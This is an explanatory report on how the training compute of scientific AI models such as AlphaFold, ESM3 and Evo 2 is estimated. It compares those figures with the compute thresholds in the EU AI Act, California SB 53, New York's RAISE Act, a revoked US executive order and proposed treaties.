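# Training compute of scientific AI models compared with regulatory thresholds

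## What is training compute, and how is it worked out for a model?

Several laws and treaty proposals sort AI models by training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train them, and some of the proposals would forbid training above a set amount. These rules are usually aimed at large general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. A limit based on arithmetic alone would also apply to scientific models, such as those that predict protein shapes, forecast the weather or search for new materials, if their training exceeded it.

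Comparing a model with a regulatory threshold requires a figure for its training compute. Developers often leave this figure out of their papers, so outsiders have to estimate it, sometimes with an error of a factor of ten or more.

A model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs examples through the model and adjusts the parameters a little at a time so that the output improves. Developers of language models split their text into tokens, each a word or part of one. In a protein model, a token is usually a single amino acid, one link in the protein's chain. Training consists of multiplying and adding numbers, and each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, warn against confusing this total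 with the speed of a chip, which is measured in FLOP per second. Nvidia's A100, a common training chip of the early 2020s, has a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, it performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week.

Because the totals vary so much, people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, 10²⁴ FLOP is two orders of magnitude more than 10²² FLOP. The thresholds in laws and proposals range from 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP.

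### Why regulators use it

The main advantage of regulating by training compute is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, from the planned design and amount of data, so a regulator can attach duties to a model before it exists. Heim and Koessler add that the figure is easy to calculate, and that a company that rents out chips can check how much computation a customer used without seeing the model or the data. A developer also can't easily evade a threshold by using less compute, because with a given design and training method, that generally produces a worse model. Finally, training costs more as compute rises. At the chip prices they assumed in 2024, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million and a run of 10²⁶ about $70 million, so thresholds at those levels exclude most small laboratories.

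Training compute does not measure danger or scientific value. It is used as an indicator of risk because models trained with more compute tend to make fewer prediction errors, models with fewer errors tend to have more abilities, and models with more abilities tend to pose more risk. Heim and Koessler accept that each of these correlations is imperfect and call compute a "very crude proxy". As algorithms improve, models also need less compute to reach the same ability. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, add that the link between ability and the compute used in the main training run has weakened, partly because developers now get some gains by letting a model compute for longer while it answers.

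Both studies are about general-purpose models. For scientific models the link can be even looser. *xTrimoPGLM* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with about 100 billion parameters that beat the previous best methods on 15 of 18 protein tasks. But when it predicted the effects of mutations with no extra training for that task, its rank correlation with measured results was 0.399. ESM2-650M, a much smaller model from Meta, scored 0.417 with about 1/140 of the training compute.

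### Counting the operations

Anyone who knows a model's design and the amount of data that went through it can count the operations directly. For a dense transformer there is a shortcut. (The transformer is the standard design for language models, and "dense" means that every parameter takes part in processing every token.)

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens processed

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains step by step how the 6 comes from the way training works. Epoch AI is a research group that keeps a large database of AI models.

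1. In the forward pass, a token goes through the model. Each parameter multiplies one incoming number, and the computer adds the product to a running sum. That makes 2 FLOP per parameter.
2. In the backward pass, the computer works out how to change the parameters so as to reduce the error. For each layer of the model it calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters, and also how it depends on the layer's inputs, since the layer before needs that result. Each calculation costs about as much as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 FLOP per parameter.
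3. The change to the parameters itself costs little, because developers normally run a large batch of examples before each change.

The token count in the formula is the number of tokens processed during training, including repeats. If a model is trained on its full dataset five times, the count is five times the number of tokens in the dataset.

The shortcut is approximate even for language models. Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count for the original transformer of 2017 is 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The shortcut, with 213 million parameters and 7.5 billion tokens, gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, which is more than a third too high. The main reason is that more than a quarter of that small model's parameters are in lookup tables for words, and looking up a word takes no arithmetic. These tables matter much less in large models. For a "mixture of experts" model, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters,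 the shortcut uses only the active parameters.

### Estimating from the hardware

The other method starts from the machines:

Training compute ≈ chips × peak speed of one chip × seconds of training × utilisation

The paper may give the number of chips and the length of the run, sometimes combined as "chip-days". The manufacturer's data sheet gives the peak speed, but one has to know which number format the run used, since a chip handles 16-bit numbers much faster than 32-bit ones. Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the run achieved. It is always below 100%, because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and the work rarely divides evenly among them. Measured rates that Epoch AI collected include 25% for OpenAI's GPT-3, 56.5% for Google's LaMDA, and 43% to 52% for a team from Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft that was trying to raise the rate.

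Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which gives the current rules for the group's database, puts typical utilisation for large runs at 30% to 50%. Epoch AI prefers to count operations whenever a paper gives enough detail, because the hardware method usually involves guessing utilisation. Guessing the number format can cause a larger error. The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, reported that they ran one chip for one week but didn't report the format, which could change the estimate by a factor of four. Estimates can also differ because chips can do a multiplication and an addition in one instruction, which some papers count as one operation and Epoch AI, like the data sheets, counts as two.

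When neither method is possible, Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's training compute by comparing its test scores with those of models whose compute is known. Epoch AI built this procedure on tests for language models, so it is of little help with a model that outputs weather maps.

### One model, both methods

Both methods can be used on the protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B because Chen and colleagues published enough detail about it. The Chinese biotechnology company BioMap Research and Tsinghua University trained the model on 1 trillion tokens from 18 January to 30 June 2023, using 96 servers with eight A100 chips each.

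The counting method multiplies 6 FLOP per parameter per token by 10¹¹ parameters and 10¹² tokens, which gives 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Chen and colleagues counted in more detail, adding up the matrix multiplications in each layer, and got 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* also gives about 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

For the hardware method, 768 chips each running at a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second for 163 days (14.1 million seconds) would perform about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the count is right, utilisation was only about 18%. Someone who knew only the chips and the dates, and assumed the usual utilisation of 30% to 50%, would have estimated 1.0 to 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

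| Estimate for xTrimoPGLM-100B | FLOP |
|---|---|
| 6 × parameters × distinct tokens in the dataset (a mistake) | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| 6 × parameters × tokens processed | 6 × 10²³ |
| Layer-by-layer count by Chen and colleagues | 6.2 × 10²³ |
| The same count with recomputed steps added | about 8 × 10²³ |
| Hardware at 30% utilisation | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Hardware at 50% utilisation | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Hardware at peak speed | 3.4 × 10²⁴ |

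Part of the gap comes from repeated calculations. To save memory, the developers had the chips discard intermediate results and recalculate them during the backward pass, which adds roughly one more forward pass. Chen and colleagues leave this work out of their count. Including it raises the amount of arithmetic by about a third and utilisation to about 24%. The paper also mentions numerous hardware failures early in the run, and time that chips spend idle during repairs still counts towards the run's length. The end date was in some doubt for a time too. Epoch AI noted that a July 2023 preprint described the training as still under way.

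The mistake in the table's top row is easy to make. The dataset holds about 200 billion tokens, but the model went through them about five times on average, with extra weight on the better data. Using the size of the dataset as the number of tokens processed therefore gives an estimate about five times too low.

So for a well-documented model of a standard design, two reasonable estimates could differ by a factor of nearly three, with a threshold of 10²⁴ between them. Developers can estimate compute more accurately because they have the logs. The European Commission (2025) describes a hardware-based and an architecture-based approach in the annex to its guidelines on general-purpose models, and the news site PPC Land reports that developers may use either one if the estimate is accurate to within 30%. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator can compare the results of both approaches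 to check what a developer has declared.

### Where the rule of 6 fails

The shortcut assumes that each parameter is used for one multiplication and one addition per token in the forward pass. But many scientific models use the same parameters many times on a single example. If a layer of 2,000 parameters in an image model is applied at 40,000 positions in a picture, one forward pass through the layer takes 160 million FLOP. The shortcut would double the number of parameters and give only 4,000.

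Graph networks, which are common in weather and materials models, have the same property. A graph network represents the atmosphere or a crystal as points with links between them, and it applies one small set of parameters to every point and another to every link. Its compute therefore depends on the number of points and links, which can't be worked out from the parameter count. Epoch AI's more general method for such designs is to count the network's connections instead of its parameters, allow 2 FLOP per connection for the forward pass, and multiply by three to include the backward pass. This works, but it requires a detailed description of the model or its code.

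AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model of how proteins and other molecules fit together, departs further from the rule. *MegaFold* (La, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) measured how an open-source version of it behaves in training. The model has only about 500 million parameters, but besides a list of tokens it keeps a table, called the pair representation, with an entry for every pair of tokens. A training example of 384 tokens has 147,456 pairs, so a parameter that acts on this table requires 384 times the computation that the rule assumes. Attention, the operation through which different parts of the input influence one another, adds further computation. On the pair table, the number of attention scores grows with the cube of the number of tokens. Each time one attention unit runs, it computes about 57 million scores for 384 tokens, and would compute eight times as many for twice the length.

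The last part of the model is a diffusion module, which learns to recover the positions of atoms from noise. In training it may process 48 randomly rotated and shifted copies of each structure, so it runs 48 times for every pass through the rest of the model. AlphaFold models also use recycling, which means they feed their intermediate output back through the main network. During training the backward pass covers only the last of these rounds, so the usual assumption that the backward pass takes twice as much compute as the forward pass does not hold. One can still count the compute layer by layer, but this requires knowing the length of the examples, the number of rounds and the number of copies, and developers may change these settings partway through training.

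Utilisation is also harder to guess, so the hardware method does not make the estimate reliable. La and colleagues found that preparing the evolutionary data for one training step took 2 to 60 seconds on ordinary processors, and the training chips stood idle for part of that time. Each step also started more than 100 times as many small programs on the chip as a step of a similarly sized language model, and each program added a delay. With better software, the team made training steps up to 1.73 times faster on Nvidia chips, while the amount of arithmetic stayed nearly the same. Assuming the same utilisation before and after this change would therefore give two different compute figures for the same training.

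Epoch AI gives each training compute estimate in its database a margin of error meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. An estimate marked "confident" may be off by a factor of 3 in either direction, a "likely" one by a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one by a factor of about 31. A language model with published parameter and token counts belongs in the "confident" category, but a scientific model with an unusual design and few published details about its training can easily fall into a less certain one.

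Errors in a compute estimate matter more the closer a model is to a threshold. Heim and Koessler think the exact method of measurement is not critical, because the compute of the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year, so a fourfold error shifts the crossing date by only about a year. That argument is reasonable for general models on their way past 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, but weaker for a scientific model that stays near a low threshold. Suppose the best estimate for a protein model is 3 × 10²² FLOP. Even with the factor of 3, the true figure could be anything from 10²² to 9 × 10²², so the model might or might not exceed a threshold of 5 × 10²². The same model would still need about 100 times as much compute to reach a threshold of 10²⁶, even if the estimate were too low by the full factor of 31.

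## Which compute thresholds exist, and what does each one trigger?

The compute thresholds in force in the European Union and the United States impose duties on developers, such as publishing information about a model or reporting accidents, but do not limit how large a model may be. Bans on training above a set amount of compute exist only in proposed treaties, for example in *Article IV* of a draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of AI smarter than humans.

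Most thresholds also have a second condition, about the model's data, output or range of uses. For scientific models, this condition can matter more than training compute, because it may exclude them however much compute they used.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Source | Status, December 2026 | Consequence | Second condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | MIRI draft treaty, *Article IV* | Proposal | Permission: developer reports before training, and an agency may refuse | None |
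| 10²³ | MIRI draft treaty, *Article IV* | Proposal | Ban | Post-training only |
| 10²³ | US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | Report to the government | Trained primarily on biological sequence data |
| 10²³ | Guidelines to the EU AI Act | In use, not legally binding | Duty: documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Generates language, or images or video from text |
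| 10²⁴ | MIRI draft treaty, *Article IV* | Proposal | Ban | None, but carve-outs are possible |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act, Article 51 | In force | Duty: notify, assess and reduce risks, report incidents | Must be a general-purpose model |
| 10²⁶ | US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | Report to the government | None |
| 10²⁶ | California, SB 53 | In force | Duty: publish information, report incidents | Must be a "foundation model" |
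| 10²⁶ | New York, RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Duty: as in California, plus registration of large developers | Must be a "foundation model" |

### 10²⁶ FLOP in the United States

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required companies to report regularly to the federal government if they were developing "dual-use foundation models", large models that could also help someone cause serious harm. The reports were to cover the companies' plans, their protection of the model's parameters against theft, and their tests for dangerous abilities. The Secretary of Commerce was to define which models counted. Until then, as Epoch AI explains, the requirement applied to "any model" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to models trained primarily on biological sequences with more than 10²³.

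The 10²⁶ rule had no condition about purpose or data, so on a plain reading it would have applied to a weather model of that size as well as to a chatbot. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and neither threshold has applied since.

California kept the number but narrowed the kind of model. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, gives the definitions. A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, and a foundation model must meet all of these conditions:

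- Its developer trained it on a broad data set.
- Its developer designed it for generality of output.
- Users can adapt it to a wide range of distinctive tasks.

The law firm Orrick's guide, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), notes that the total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original run. The total counts both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by switching to whole-number arithmetic.

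A model that forecasts the weather from weather records would not be a foundation model at any size. A protein model is harder to classify, because its data may come from every branch of life and biologists may adapt it to dozens of tasks, but all of those tasks concern proteins. The legislature did not define "broad" or "wide range", so a court would have to decide whether a protein model qualifies.

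In California, a frontier developer's duties depend partly on its revenue. Anyone who trains a frontier model must publish a short report before releasing it, including its intended uses and the languages it supports. The developer must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliated companies, must also publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise the results of their assessments. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The causes it lists include expert-level help with a biological weapon.

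California's legislators recognised that compute might be a poor guide to danger. They warned in their findings that smaller companies' foundation models could also pose catastrophic risks in future, which might require another law. For now, the state only encourages developers to report incidents involving foundation models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

New York now uses nearly the same definition as California. The legislature's original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, passed in June 2025, applied to models that exceeded 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. If a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs $70 million, as Heim and Koessler estimate, the cost condition would have excluded models just above the compute threshold. The governor signed the act in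 December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment dropped the cost condition and adopted California's definition.

The amending bill, S. 8828, is reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. It confirms the figure of 10²⁶ and differs from the Californian law in several ways:

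- A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of 15 days.
- Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.
- Accredited colleges and universities in New York are exempt when they do academic research on AI models. So is Empire AI, a computing consortium of the state's research institutions.
- A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file.

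The rule on disclosure statements is a registration requirement, though it is closer to a ban than any other provision in either state's law. The statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contact persons, and the company pays a share of the regulator's costs. A company that has registered can train a model of any size.

### The lower threshold for biology

Order 14110's second threshold was a thousand times lower than its first. It covered models trained "using primarily biological sequence data" with more than 10²³ operations. It triggered the same duty to report, but companies did not need the government's approval to train such a model.

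In early 2024, Epoch AI examined which models this would affect. It collected information on nearly a hundred biological sequence models and estimated the training compute of 46 systems. Only xTrimoPGLM-100B, the protein model from the previous section, clearly exceeded the threshold, at about six times the limit. Even that model might never have led to a report, since its Chinese developers had finished training it four months before Biden signed the order.

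More than a dozen other models, including Meta's ESM2-15B and the DNA model Nucleotide Transformer, were trained with at least 10²² FLOP, which is within a factor of ten of the threshold. The order therefore placed few duties on biologists in 2024, but the next generation of models could have brought many more of them under it.

Epoch AI took the word "primarily" to mean that biological sequences made up most of the training data. On that reading, a developer could train a model on a large amount of biological data without reporting it, as long as the model trained on even more data of other kinds. For example, Galactica-120B, a language model for science that Meta released in 2022, used more than 10²³ FLOP, and its training data included the protein database UniProt and the genetic database RefSeq. But most of the data was text, so Galactica probably fell outside the biology rule, and it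 was far below the general threshold of 10²⁶.

The gap would have been wider for a larger model. Epoch AI considered a language model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP on about 10 trillion tokens. Even if the training data included all of the roughly 7 billion known protein sequences, biological data would still be a minority. If the average sequence has 300 amino acids, the proteins come to about 2 trillion tokens, or a fifth of the total. Proportionally, about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would go to training on biological data. That is 20 times the biology threshold, but the developer would not have to report anything.

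Epoch AI warned that such a model might match or exceed the abilities of smaller, purely biological models that did have to be reported. This would need to be tested, because adding text to the training data could help or hurt a model's performance on proteins. But under the rule's wording, whether a model had to be reported depended on the share of biological data, even though the amount seems more relevant to what a model can learn about biology. A threshold for the compute used on biological sequences would have closed this gap, but developers would have had to account for each kind of data separately.

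California and New York did not adopt a separate threshold for biology. Neither state's law applies to a protein model or a weather model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP.

### 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models" separately from other AI. It defines these as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before their release on the market. The European Commission may regard a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP, and it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

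The lower figure comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission intends to apply the law, rather than from the Act itself. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language (as text or audio) or turn text into images or video. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, so a developer could challenge the Commission's reading.

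The 10²³ FLOP threshold reflects a recital in the Act's explanatory preamble, which says that models with at least a billion parameters and trained on a large amount of data should count as general. By the rule of 6, a billion-parameter model reaches 10²³ FLOP after processing about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission first proposed 10²², as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes, and raised the figure after a public consultation. It did so because it decided that the earlier draft's example models below 10²³, which academic groups and research non-profits had trained purely for research, did not represent the models the Act should cover.

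The Commission included the condition about output because it believes that models that generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other type of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. The guidelines give examples of models that are out of scope even though they were trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold. One is a model trained specifically for "modelling weather patterns or physical systems". It is exempt as long as it can't generate text, speech, or images or video from text, and can perform only a narrow set of tasks. A chess program is exempt for the same reasons. A model that transcribes speech meets the formal criterion because it produces text, but the Commission exempts it too if transcription is all it does well.

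These examples are a firmer basis for exempting most specialised scientific models in the EU than the compute threshold is. A weather model could use 100 times the training compute in the Commission's example and still not be a general-purpose model. However, the Commission would treat a model as general-purpose if it does not meet the criterion but "exceptionally" displays significant generality. A weather model that could also discuss its forecasts in ordinary language would no longer match the example.

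The provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider from outside the EU also needs a representative there. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, under certain conditions, a provider of an open-source model may skip the documentation and the representative but must still have the copyright policy and publish the summary. "Provider" means whoever places the model on the EU market under their own name, and offering it as a download can count as placing it on the market.

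Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's official online text, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This classes it as a model with systemic risk. The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the European Parliament's regularly updated briefing *AI Act* (2025) describes as a response to problems such as missing technical standards. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 keeps the 10²⁵ threshold.

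The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The Commission expects developers to estimate the total before the main run starts, so a notification may be due before any training has happened. In the notification, the provider must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain the method, but it does not have to ask for permission. It must then evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft. Open-source models are not exempt at this level.

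A provider can argue in its notification that the model doesn't belong in this class. The developer of a large scientific model that also generates text might do so by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced general models. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. Citing safeguards doesn't help, because the Commission regards them as ways to manage the risk rather than as evidence that there is none.

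The Commission can also place a general-purpose model with compute below 10²⁵ in this class, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. *Annex 13*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the criteria, lists the number of parameters and the quality or size of the data set alongside compute.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Restricting access can keep a model off the European market, but exceeding a compute threshold does not automatically trigger a restriction.

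Researchers disagree about whether these rules can already cover ESM3, a protein model whose largest version used about 10²⁴ FLOP. Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law*, argues that the Commission could cover it by clarifying its guidelines, because they require a model to generate language but don't specify human language, and ESM3 generates protein sequences. She suggests the Commission could instead use its exception for models of unusual generality, since ESM3 works with the sequence, structure and function of proteins. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, also want the model regulated but conclude that it currently appears not to be. They note that the language abilities the Commission describes are those of human language, and that the guidelines exempt a model of "physical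 systems" that closely resembles ESM3. This makes Hopkins's argument from generality stronger than her argument from language. The Act also gives the generality argument some support, because ESM3 has more than a billion parameters and Annex XIII lists biological sequences among the types of input and output to consider. Qureshi and colleagues attribute 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the smallest version, which anyone can download, but its 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens they cite imply only about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. That version would miss the 10²³ criterion even if protein sequences counted as language. The Commission also can't designate ESM3 as a systemic risk without first classifying it as general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues would prefer it to do both under a broader reading of the Act and then revise the guidelines. They also discuss amending the Act to remove the precondition,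 and adding biological models to the EU's export controls.

### Treaties that would ban training

In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty whose main provision is a worldwide ban on developing AI systems above a compute threshold (*An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

MIRI's more recent proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Its members would locate the world's AI chips and monitor their use. The ban concerns new training, so people could continue to use existing AI. The agreement would also restrict research on AI algorithms, so its effects on science would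 not come from the compute cap alone. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

The rules on training are in *Article IV*, which divides training runs by size:

1. Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without oversight or approval.
2. From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, the country concerned must report the run in advance to an international agency, the ISIA, which can refuse it.
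3. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is forbidden. Post-training is already forbidden above 10²³ FLOP.

The compute threshold is the only condition in these rules, so they apply to a model of proteins or ocean currents just as they do to a chatbot. They bind universities and companies as well as governments, because each country must prevent violations by anyone in its jurisdiction.

The rules for the middle range go well beyond the reporting duties in American and European law. A report must include all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP, and the agency's staff must have supervised access to all the data. For a medical model this could include patient records, which is presumably why the draft requires logs of who accessed the data and protections against copying. The agency may refuse the run if access is insufficient. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the run counts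 as approved. However, the agency can extend this period as often as it likes, and a country's only remedy is to appeal against excessive delay. During training the agency may ask for copies of the unfinished model. If it sees worrying abilities or behaviour, it can order a pause in that run or in a whole "class of training runs", so concerns about one protein model could interrupt the training of others.

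Many scientific groups can afford runs in this range. At the 2024 prices underlying Heim and Koessler's figures, 10²² FLOP costs about $7,000 and 10²⁴ about $700,000. A university group running 32 A100 chips at 40% utilisation would reach 10²² FLOP in about a month.

The developer of the Commission's example, a weather model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, would have no duties under the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Under *Article IV*, the same developer would need the agency's approval to train the model, and a slightly larger training run would be illegal without a carve-out.

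The treaty's Executive Council could create carve-outs by a two-thirds majority. The drafters' examples are safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities conducted in ways that the agency's Director-General considers safe. A carve-out could permit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP under the agency's oversight, or establish a presumption that the agency will approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. A drug-design model might plausibly qualify as medical technology. Weather forecasting, materials science and mathematics are not listed, so they would have to qualify as other safe activities.

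No field would be exempt from the start, because the clause provides only that carve-outs "may" be authorised. In Scher and colleagues' version, the Executive Council initially has only two members, the United States and China. If the two-thirds rule applied to that council's votes, either country could block a carve-out for any area of science.

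## How much compute did the leading biology models use?

The biology models with the largest published figures used between 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. AlphaFold 2, the best-known model in the field, used about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 1/750 of the compute of Evo 2, the largest model in the table.

| Model | Works on | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGenome, single run | DNA | about 450 million | about 2 × 10²⁰ | Estimate from hardware |
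| ESM3, small | Proteins | 1.4 billion | 6.7 × 10²⁰ and 2.7 × 10²¹ (two runs) | Developers |
| AlphaFold 2 | Proteins | 93 million | about 3 × 10²¹ | Estimate from hardware |
| Evo 2, 1B | DNA | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²¹ | Rule of 6 |
| Evo 1 | DNA | 7 billion | 1.26 × 10²² | Developers |
| ESMC, 300M | Proteins | 300 million | 1.26 × 10²² | Developers |
| ESMC, 600M | Proteins | 600 million | 2.17 × 10²² | Developers |
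| ESM3, medium | Proteins | 7.7 billion | 2.47 × 10²² | Developers |
| AlphaFold 3 | Proteins and other molecules | about 500 million | about 4 × 10²² | Estimate from hardware |
| Evo 2, 7B | DNA | 6.5 billion | 9.4 × 10²² | Rule of 6 |
| ESMC, 6B | Proteins | 6 billion | 2.37 × 10²³ | Developers |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Proteins | 100 billion | 6.2 × 10²³ | Developers |
| ESM3, large | Proteins | 98.5 billion | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | Developers |
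| Evo 2, 40B | DNA | 40.3 billion | 2.25 × 10²⁴ | Developers |

### AlphaFold and similar models

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind published it in 2021, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. The model learned mainly from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that biologists had worked out by experiment.

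DeepMind described the hardware, so the hardware method works here. Training one network took 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chip about 11 days: a week for the main stage and four days for fine-tuning. Each chip has two cores and a peak speed of 123 trillion FLOP per second, so one core has a peak speed of 61.5 trillion. Utilisation is a guess, and 40% is a reasonable one:

128 cores × 61.5 × 10¹² FLOP per second × 950,400 seconds × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10²¹ FLOP

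Mistaking the 128 cores for 128 chips doubles the estimate to 6.0 × 10²¹ FLOP. Varying utilisation across its usual range of 30% to 50% changes the estimate less, giving 2.2 to 3.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. The released system contains five variants of the network, so producing all of them took more compute than the estimate for one.

The rule of 6 would underestimate AlphaFold 2's training compute by a factor of more than 1,500. The model processed about 10 million training examples of 256 amino acids each, then 1.5 million of 384, or about 3 billion tokens. For a model with 93 million parameters, the rule gives less than 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. This is too low because AlphaFold 2, like AlphaFold 3, applies its parameters to a table of all pairs of amino acids. It also processes many related sequences alongside the one whose shape it predicts.

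AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and drug molecules. Estimates of its training compute lie near 4 × 10²² FLOP, about 14 times the figure for AlphaFold 2. One can reach that number by assuming 256 A100 chips, 20 days and 30% utilisation:

256 chips × 312 × 10¹² FLOP per second × 1,728,000 seconds × 0.3 ≈ 4.1 × 10²² FLOP

Even 30% utilisation may be too high an estimate, since La and colleagues found that chips training an open-source version of the model often stood idle. The hardware still sets an upper limit. At 100% utilisation, which no real run reaches, the original model's chips would perform 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP in 20 days, and AlphaFold 2's 128 cores would perform 7.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in 11 days.

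Researchers at MIT and the drug-discovery company Recursion released Boltz-2 in 2025. Its design is similar to AlphaFold 3's. Besides the structure, it predicts how strongly a candidate drug binds to its target. A few times 10²² FLOP seems plausible for its training compute, but this is only a rough guess. The paper on its predecessor, Boltz-1, estimates that AlphaFold 3 needed about four times as much computing time as Boltz-1, which would put Boltz-1 near 10²² FLOP.

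These models need little compute partly because they don't have to learn everything about evolution during training. Before AlphaFold 2 makes a prediction, a separate program searches databases for related proteins from other species. If two amino acids tend to change together across species, they probably touch in the folded protein, and AlphaFold 2 has learned to use such patterns. A protein language model has to learn the patterns themselves from billions of sequences during training, which takes far more compute.

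### ESM3 and ESMC

ESM3 is a protein language model from EvolutionaryScale, a company founded by former Meta researchers. It handles a protein's sequence, structure and function together, and is trained to fill in hidden parts of this information. A biologist can therefore specify, for example, the positions of a few key atoms and have the model propose the rest of the protein. EvolutionaryScale used it to design a fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest one known.

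The developers published unusually complete figures. Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, report 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the largest version, which has 98.5 billion parameters. Its training took 430,000 steps with about 4.2 million tokens in each, or 1.8 trillion tokens altogether. The rule of 6 reproduces their total:

6 × 98.5 × 10⁹ parameters × 1.8 × 10¹² tokens ≈ 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP

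The size of ESM3's dataset is often given as 771 billion tokens, which is the number of unique tokens. The model went through the data about 2.3 times on average, so putting 771 billion into the formula gives only about 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half the reported figure. This can confuse anyone checking the figure against a source such as the Evo 2 paper, which lists 771 billion tokens next to 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a comparison of large models.

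ESM3 also comes in two smaller sizes:

- The medium version has 7.7 billion parameters and processed about 550 billion tokens, which took 2.47 × 10²² FLOP.
- The small version has 1.4 billion parameters, and Hayes and colleagues list two training runs for it. One processed about 80 billion tokens and took 6.72 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The other processed about 320 billion and took 2.7 × 10²¹.

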